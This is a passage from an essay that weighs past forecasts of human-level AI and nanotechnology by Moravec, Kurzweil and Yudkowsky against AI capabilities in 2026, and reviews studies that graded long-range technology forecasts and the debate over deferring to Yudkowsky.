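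Moravec came closer. He expected large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to process big training sets under human supervision and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. In a discussion of his paper published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he said that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence by imitating conscious thought. He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and needs a vast store of knowledge. But he was wrong about the order of events. He expected robots to develop from the bottom up, as animal brains had, but the AI of 2026 is much better at mathematics than at housework.

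The general idea was much older than any of these forecasts. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns might require a machine whose individual components have no simple, describable job. A neural network is such a machine. In 1963, Shannon wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, but they took five decades.

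### Were the hardware curves right?

Large networks need a lot of computing, so the forecasters who followed its price were at least watching something relevant. Kurzweil fitted a formula to a century of calculating machines. For the year *Y*, it gives the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy as

10^(6 × 3.4^((*Y* − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil used the formula to predict that in about 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his later book, gives the same year but halves the computing power required.

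Moravec expected 10¹⁴ instructions a second for about $1,000 in the 2020s. The table uses 2025 as his date and assumes steady growth from 10⁹ in 1998. It compares both forecasts with two graphics cards that Nvidia launched at $999, the Titan X of 2015 and the RTX 5080 of 2025. The figures for the cards come from Nvidia's specifications, and the prices exclude the rest of the computer.

| Operations a second for about $1,000 | 2015 | 2025 | Doubling time |
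|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's path | 1.4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 1.6 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| Graphics card, ordinary arithmetic | 6 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 3.1 years |
| Graphics card, fastest low-precision arithmetic | 6 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 years |

Moravec's forecast did well. The 2025 card reached a little over half his target in ordinary arithmetic, with several years of the decade to go, and nine times the target in the very rough arithmetic that many neural networks can tolerate.

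Kurzweil's curve for computing power was about five times too high in 2015. By 2025 it was about 900 times too high for ordinary arithmetic and 55 times too high for the least precise kind. The 55-fold figure is fairer to him, because he said that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed simple neural-network calculations. His mistake was to expect computing power to double ever faster. He already put the rate at once a year in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*. Computerwoche listed his predictions that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020 and that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025, neither of which came true.

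He was closer on supercomputers. He expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2010, and the fastest machine passed that mark in 2012 by theoretical peak speed and in 2013 by measured speed.

By 2005 a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴. Anyone who believed that sufficient hardware would quickly lead to human-level AI should have expected it soon afterwards, at least in the richest laboratories. Moravec's answer was that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when there were millions of inexpensive people, so AI research would have to wait until that much computing power became affordable.

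That assumption was badly wrong. Four American companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Moravec had noticed the reason in the same paper. Once a big computer has trained a program, anyone can copy it, so a company can spread the cost of training over millions of users instead of comparing it with one person's wages. The forecasters concentrated on how much computing a fixed sum would buy, but the sums grew enormously as well.

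### AI in October 2026

The systems now available are far more general than those of 2015. METR, a research group that tests AI, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though METR later lowered some of the recent figures by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours. Most of the tasks are software work, so these figures may not apply to other jobs.

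Difficult tests have also become easy very quickly:

- FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected version.
- ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI scored 0.5% at its release in March 2026. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI.

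AI now does part of the work of developing AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

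AI's economic effect is still modest compared with what the forecasters imagined. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

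People now disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. OpenAI claims that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation that runs the test is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, also disputes that it is. If human-level AI has to cover the full range of intellectual work, the sceptics have the better case for now. A system that could do all of a company's intellectual work would not need people to supervise its research, and would probably have a clearer effect on its buyers' financial results.

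### How late is too late?

In 2000 the Singularity Institute expected its project to succeed by about 2010, and Yudkowsky forecast 2020 for a world without the project. Human-level AI has still not arrived after 26 years, so the actual wait is at least 2.6 times as long as the first forecast allowed and at least 1.3 times as long as the second.

The forecasters can be defended as right but early only if there is a limit on how late a forecast can be, and none of them set one in advance. If no delay could count against a forecast of 2010, the date added nothing to the claim that human-level AI will come eventually, which even Aaronson, who expected it to take centuries, could have accepted. A generous rule would give each forecast twice its stated time. Under that rule, the Institute's forecast of 2008 would have expired in 2016 and its forecast of 2010 in 2020, long before today's systems,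 while Yudkowsky's forecast of 2020 would remain open until 2040.

The defence looks better when the early forecasters are compared with the most confident sceptics. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, to take a purely illustrative date, the Institute would have predicted ten years for something that took thirty, an error of a factor of three. Moravec's later date, 2050, would be too long by a factor of about 1.6. Someone who said in 2008 that it would take three centuries, a moderate reading of Aaronson's guess, would be wrong by a factor of nearly fourteen. The early forecasters would then deserve credit for taking the prospect seriously when most experts did not, though Moravec also did so with a much smaller error.

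A forecast's reasons also matter, because good reasons are evidence that the forecaster will be right again. Moravec argued that AI improves as researchers get more computing power, and the ImageNet results are a good example. His reasoning deserves credit even if his dates prove wrong. Yudkowsky assumed that a small team with a few hundred thousand dollars could build the core of a mind, which would then improve itself very suddenly. Instead, AI advanced through expensive work by thousands of people, in steps that outsiders could measure each year. If human-level AI comes this way, it will not show that his seed AI plan was sound but ahead of its time.

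He could fairly reply that the most important part of his argument was the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that this loop has now started. The Anthropic figures are some evidence that it has. He seems to deserve partial credit for predicting the loop but none yet for predicting its speed, because he imagined a program rewriting itself in an afternoon, while the loop of 2026 depends on data centres, long training runs and human supervisors.

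Forecasters who named the late 2020s or later don't need the defence that they were merely early. Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030, Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is 2029, and Moravec's dates for human-level robots were 2040 and 2050. If a machine passes the agreed test in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, even though his hardware curve was much too steep and he favoured brain scanning. That would not vindicate the forecasts of 2010, which other people made for other reasons. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, Moravec will have been one of the few enthusiasts of the 1990s who were too cautious.

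## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts when someone checks?

Ray Kurzweil reported that 86% of his predictions for 2009 came true. Volunteers who graded predictions from the same book found that 30–42% did, and a programmer who graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions found that 7% did. Results for other forecasters range from 14% in one collection of long-range technology forecasts to 76% in another. Much of the difference comes from what the graders counted as a success. The most consistent finding is that forecasters did better with computers and communications than with other technologies.

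### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil made separate lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, so the first two groups made up 86% of the total. By "essentially correct" he meant that the predicted technology was only a few years away, which he thought fair because the book gave its dates by decade. His earlier count, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, was more favorable, with 102 of 108 predictions (94%) in those two groups.

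His explanations show how he reached such high totals. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he read this loosely, counting it as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He had also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. He read this prediction literally, counting it as true because a few companies made such displays and pointing out that he never said they would be common.

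In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked nine outside volunteers to rate 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's book. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. About 42% of their ratings were true or weakly true, and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30% of ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

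In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who made nearly 3,100 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. They were unanimous about only five statements, all of which they marked false. All five involved very realistic virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. These predictions depended on much the same technology, so one mistake about it made several of them false.

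Some readers thought Kurzweil was right but early. One suggested that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. Another thought it more likely that everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects, in which case the predictions for 2019 would mostly be true in 2039. It is too soon to test the second idea, and a late success would be weak evidence for either. Most of the predictions stay true once they become true, so his score should rise with time even if his timing was poor.

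A prediction can also come true for a reason the forecaster never considered. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. One reader judged both predictions false for 2019 but true for 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* sensibly told volunteers to ignore the pandemic's effects.

The programmer Dan Luu gave the harshest grade. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu (2022) used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which was not limited to one book or year. He argued that Kurzweil tends to overstate evidence of fast growth. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

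| Judge | Predictions | Judged right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various years | 7% |

The first three rows are the most useful comparison because they cover the same book and year. Even the more generous group of volunteers gave Kurzweil about half the score he gave himself. Other futurists have also rated their own forecasts highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines says he rated 66% of his team's forecasts from the 1990s as correct and another 22% as essentially correct.

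### Dates for human-level AI

Most predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so researchers have looked for signs of bias in the dates themselves. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50% likelihood if there was one. This makes the dates comparable but can lose information. For example, the Singularity Institute's range of 2005 to 2020 became 2012, although the Institute thought 2008 or 2010 more likely.

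About a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their career. They also give a less cynical reason to distrust the dates, which is that AI forecasters almost never get the quick feedback that helps people make good judgements.

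Their best-known result was that experts and non-experts gave much the same answers. About 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others fell in the 16-to-25-year range. But *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they took to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the entries. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

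Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation, with researchers who work specifically on AGI in a group of their own.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts differ. AGI researchers may be optimistic because optimists choose the field, as much as because of what they learned in it. Optimists also seem more likely to volunteer a date. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

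Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed had about the same time horizons as the rest. This shows that forecasters kept choosing similar time horizons. It can't show that the remaining 80 predictions were wrong, because by 2012 a prediction could have failed but none could yet have come true.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a recheck of the same collection, found a similar spread of predicted waiting times before and after 2000. If one person in 1980 and another in 2010 both say "twenty years", at most one of them is right, but both forecasts could be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks the necessary breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year, however long people have already waited. The chance of twenty years passing without it is 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so her median forecast will always be twenty years away. She can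 repeat it each decade without contradicting herself, though she is assuming that research in the meantime brought the breakthrough no closer.

### The Maes–Garreau claim

Forecasters may also choose early dates because they hope to live to see the event. In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to expect a technology they look forward to at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetimes. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Believers in the Singularity may expect it to bring a cure for ageing, in which case such a date would be just early enough to save them.

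Individual cases can support either side. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029, his date for a machine that passes the Turing test. Yudkowsky, however, was about 20 when he made his forecasts and turned 41 in 2020, the latest year in the Singularity Institute's range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes–Garreau law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Under the law, that year should nearly coincide with the predicted date for AI, but the two were within five years of each other in only 12 cases, or 22%. About 17% would be that close by chance if, for example, the differences were spread evenly over thirty years in each direction.

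AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used another test, comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people expected AI at about the time of their deaths, as the law claims, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of around 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of around 10. In the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, or practically zero. Some earlier, smaller analyses had found evidence for the law.

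Neither test rules out a looser version, that people prefer dates they will live to see. Anyone under 60 who predicts AI in twenty years can reasonably expect to be alive for it. But young and old predict similar waits, so we have no reason from these figures to think that fear of death determines the date.

### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

Researchers have to go back further to find long-range technology forecasts whose dates have all passed. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became a leading futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list in 2002. The grades, from best to worst, were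 "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45% of the forecasts received an average grade of "Okay" or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected twice as many. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser points to a second list in the book as evidence that this was more than a fairly weak endorsement. That list contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The odds for an innovation on the second list could therefore be as high as five to one in favour, a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list likelier still.

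At 90% for each of the hundred, their Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If they meant only 65%, near the bottom of the milder reading that Muehlhauser considers, the score is still 0.29. They were overconfident on either reading, unless we treat the list as a collection of things worth thinking about and not as a forecast. Kahn and Wiener did say elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

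About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that by 1967 the technologies behind computing and communications were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Experts gave their highest grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers. They gave their lowest to the forecasts of short- and long-term human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles.

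### Military technology for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a similar split. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology in 2020 from 1990s works by five authors, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and each forecast got at least four grades.

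The average grade was 0.76, far above Kahn and Wiener's 45%. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. If a grade of 0.5 or more counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, as did 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 200.

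The rules for success were generous. A technology counted, however rare or expensive, if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, sold it, or used it even experimentally. The scientists graded the forecasts in 2018, two years early, which if anything should have lowered the scores. Some forecasts were also not very daring. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, although the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, had first flown in 1989. The scientists mostly gave that forecast half marks.

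Kott and Perconti give an even higher figure, 89%, for the share of forecasts that pointed to a promising line of research where work continues. This measure is too lenient to be much use, because a forecast of commercial fusion power by 2020 would probably have passed.

### Does a longer horizon make forecasts worse?

The evidence is mixed on whether technology forecasts get less accurate as they look further ahead. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which about 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% at longer ones. Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, later led a larger one for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports, including the Kahn and Wiener book, and was able to check 435 of them against later records. All looked at least ten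 years ahead, and about 35% succeeded. The rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond that.

The scoring rule partly explains why the longest forecasts did so well. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine.

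The rule also penalises forecasts of events that happened early, which other graders often did not do. Under it, 12 of the 32 forecasts (38%) that Mullins checked from *The Year 2000* succeeded, slightly below Albright's figure for the book's hundred innovations.

Both studies used the same scoring rule, so it doesn't explain why 14% of forecasts succeeded in the earlier study and 35% in the later one. The later study also covered population, energy and the economy, but that doesn't explain the gap either, because 37% of its technology forecasts succeeded. Its sample may have been better, since Open Philanthropy chose the reports partly for their analytical rigour.

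Mullins also compared methods:

- extending a numerical trend: 48% successful
- extending a trend described in words: 41%
- mathematical models: 38%
- games and scenarios: 30%
- asking experts: 16%

These figures are weak evidence that forecasters should trust trends over experts. All the forecasts in the expert group came from one report, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964, and half of those in the numerical group came from a UN report on urban and rural population. The difference in accuracy could come from the reports or their subjects as much as from the methods. But the earlier study also found numerical methods the most accurate, so the conclusion may well be right.

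Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time in Mullins's test, slightly less often than uninformed guesses, which would succeed about 21% of the time. Mullins nevertheless concluded that every method beat guessing. The statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence against this. With only 58 expert forecasts, it found none, but that doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing.

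Mullins also concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early, but this applies only to forecasts of events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 236 had a known date of fulfilment. Most of the others were presumably too optimistic, because the event had not occurred when Mullins checked, but the calculation could not include them. It would have excluded a forecast of assemblers by 2015 for the same reason.

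### What the percentages leave out

All these studies had to turn loosely worded predictions into claims that someone could mark true or false, and how they did this affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil received half credit, all of it for the prediction that local roads would mostly stay the same.

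Vague wording also leaves room for honest disagreement and misunderstanding. Armstrong's volunteers for 2019 disagreed most about the statement that computing would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Their marks on the five-point scale were almost as divided as possible. Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, because the American army had used the bazooka since 1942.

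Judges who know what happened can easily read an ambiguous forecast as right or wrong depending on their opinion of the forecaster. Researchers can't avoid hindsight, but they can limit its effect by having several people grade independently and by hiding the forecaster's name. Albright, Armstrong, and Kott and Perconti all used several judges. When opinions differed, Kott and Perconti gave extra weight to the best-informed judges, which may have improved the grades but also gave the researchers more influence over them. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, which made grading easier but turned cautious forecasts into confident ones. For example, "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available".

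The biggest gap is the lack of a baseline. A 40% success rate would be remarkable if the predictions were long shots but dreadful if they were near-certainties. Armstrong told the 2019 volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, explaining that "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Luu found a 100% success rate for the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. That record is good evidence that he can recognise a rash prediction, but it doesn't mean he could predict what will be invented by 2050.

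An ideal baseline would be what other informed people expected at the time. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled experts in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations. One reader of Armstrong's results remembered reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school, when it came out, and marking in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. If that copy were found, the reader's judgments could be compared with Kurzweil's score.

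Kott and Perconti describe a small 1981 exercise on mental health care whose results can be compared with chance. The forecasters considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill. Most lists of predictions contain only things that the forecaster expects to happen, which makes this kind of check impossible. Such lists also leave out inventions that nobody predicted, a gap that Kott and Perconti acknowledge in their own work.

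Successful forecasts are more likely to be remembered than failed ones. In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 essay about life fifty years on, but journalists had much less reason to look up a forgotten essay that got everything wrong. To reduce this bias, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy commissioned a check of predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, judged the results neither great nor terrible.

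Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list and judged their record to be bad. Besides his 7% for Kurzweil, he gave Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. He found no good forecasters on the list, so he added several from memory for contrast and admitted that this might bias the comparison. He concluded that deep knowledge of a subject makes forecasts better, which is plausible, but he had picked the knowledgeable forecasters knowing that they had done well.

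Forecasters can word their predictions to make grading easier. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote a set of predictions, each in the form "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), he grades those whose outcomes are already known. He is still grading himself, but his wording leaves much less room for interpretation than Kurzweil's did.

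### Radical and incremental forecasts

The high scores come mostly from forecasts of incremental change. Kott and Perconti checked forecasts of better sensors, smarter missiles and more drones, and armies already had versions of all three. Nearly a third of the forecasts that Mullins checked were about population. To estimate how often a guess would succeed, she also assumed that every predicted event happens within 59 years. That assumption is reasonable for a city's population, but an assembler might never be built. We therefore can't use these studies to judge how often to believe someone who predicts a machine unlike any that exists.

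Kahn and Wiener's list is more relevant because it mixes the two kinds. All four of its best-rated forecasts extended technologies that people were already using in 1967. Human hibernation, one of the bottom four, needed a discovery that nobody had made. The other two failures in that group show that a forecast can fail even when the technology has been demonstrated. The United States had dug a crater about 100 metres deep with a nuclear explosive in 1962, but the method spread fallout. An American missile had intercepted a dummy warhead the same year, but interception was never cheap.

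Several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were radical, and those did badly. Besides the virtual reality, he expected three-dimensional carbon nanotube lattices to be a prevalent form of computer circuitry, but manufacturers still use silicon. One reader who had also graded the earlier predictions thought he did better on software than on hardware and biology. This is only one person's impression, but it agrees with the pattern in Albright's study and in Kott and Perconti's.

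Molecular manufacturing was a physical technology with no prototype in 2000, so forecasts of it belong with the kind that usually failed. By that standard, the Foresight Institute members' odds of 30–50% on a Grand Prize by 2015 look high, and Yudkowsky's 65% or more for nanotechnology looks very high. Albright's figures don't give an exact probability, though, because his "less than half" covers everything outside computing, from the nearly inevitable to the fanciful.

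Human-level AI is harder to classify. It is an information technology, but until it exists nobody can measure its price or performance as people did with computers. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and "insight", which requires new ideas. Project managers can forecast grind fairly well, and even video games, which take much creative work, usually come out reasonably close to their planned dates. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, although they know exactly what a proof would have to establish. Moravec's successful hardware forecast was about grind, but Armstrong and Sotala found that people who reasoned from hardware to human-level AI often failed to show that no new insight was needed.

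## Do the failed forecasts count against today's AI forecasts?

The failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who is very sure of a date, but a weak reason to think that human-level AI is far away. Critics have used them to argue that people who were badly wrong around 2000 deserve less trust now. They have also argued that nanotechnology attracted similar promises and a lot of money before it disappointed, so AI may do the same.

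### Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* after Yudkowsky published an essay that treated it as virtually certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk this century at a few percent. He wrote mostly about deference rather than Yudkowsky's arguments, because people who can't assess the arguments have to rely partly on those who have studied them. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other clever person who had spent a long time on the subject.

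Garfinkel's evidence included the nanotechnology and AI forecasts of 1999–2001, as well as the Singularity Institute's technical work. In 2001 the Institute was developing Flare, a programming language for writing a seed AI, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. He thought that little of the Institute's technical work from those years had proved useful.

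In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson asked whether economic output would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except at the very end, and suggested two to six orders of magnitude before the AI developed nanotechnology and more afterward. One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel considered such reasons far too weak for the claim. Hanson put more weight on computing power and stored knowledge, which fits the later history better, though Garfinkel notes that Hanson also praised Cyc.

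Yudkowsky's defenders made three main replies in the comments:

- He was barely 20 in 1999, and quoting his nanotechnology forecast was like digging up someone's high-school essay. Garfinkel, who had mentioned his age in the post, answered that few students found an organisation and spend years of their lives acting on an essay.
- He had disavowed the forecasts. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.
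- Garfinkel had chosen the examples because they were failures, as he said himself. One critic was confident of being able to write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement to which many of the readers belonged.

Yudkowsky's failed forecasts remain on his record despite his disavowal, but the disavowal would matter if he had also changed the way of thinking that produced them. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky had written mainly about why he was slow to see the danger of AI, and much less about why his dates were wrong. Yudkowsky has since called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Avoiding dates keeps him from repeating the old mistake, but it also gives readers fewer predictions to check.

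The third reply is the best. A list of failures can show that someone makes confident mistakes, but not how often. To find that out, we would need all of Yudkowsky's forecasts, and preferably all those made by the people Garfinkel would trust equally.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about the remedy. He argued that cautious people have clean records partly because they make few new claims. He would correct Yudkowsky's numbers but still give them a lot of weight. Suppose an organisation is useful only if certain claims are true, and Yudkowsky puts the chance of that at 90% while everyone else puts it at 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, for a combined estimate of 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. That is only twice everyone else's estimate, and he argued that grants in such an uncertain field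 seldom depend on a factor of two.

Another commenter gave an example with a much larger difference. If the chance that AI will kill everyone is 99.99%, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. But Ngo's correction would halve 99.99% to about 50%, which removes nearly all of that difference and leaves readers who apply it with much less to disagree about.

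In later published reflections on the post, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported its main claim. Yudkowsky had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel had asserted, without showing why, that the failures at least cancelled this out. He also regretted not explaining where the examples came from. He had read old papers and mailing lists some years earlier, and picked the cases that came to mind when he asked himself what had driven Yudkowsky's work at each stage. He thought he might drop the example about arguments from the mathematics of rational choice, because commenters had shown him a more charitable reading.

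Garfinkel still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of how likely it is. Both points seem right, but they apply only to Yudkowsky's confidence, and Garfinkel stressed that many other experts were very concerned about AI. Today's best-known forecast dates come from other people and rely on measurements that nobody had in 2000. Yudkowsky's failures count against those dates only if the newer forecasters reason as he did.

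### Is AI the new nanotechnology?

The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* compares the two fields in detail. Its author chose to study nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s, when it was fashionable, and at first sided with Drexler. The author recalls that people once spoke of nanotechnology as inevitable, as they now speak of AI. According to the essay, the National Nanotechnology Initiative has received up to $45 billion in federal funding since 2001.

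Although the popular idea of machines placing atoms was wrong, the essay does not conclude that nanotechnology failed, because chemists went on to produce the quantum dots in television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. This work never depended on the popular idea, so scientists lost little when the public stopped believing in it, and companies could stop using the word "nano".

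The author thinks AI companies would find this harder. The field's name implies a thinking machine, and chatbots are both its famous demonstration and its product. Investors have also put at least ten times as much money into AI as the Initiative received. If people stopped believing in human-level AI, the author would expect AI companies' valuations to fall sharply, even if the technology remained useful.

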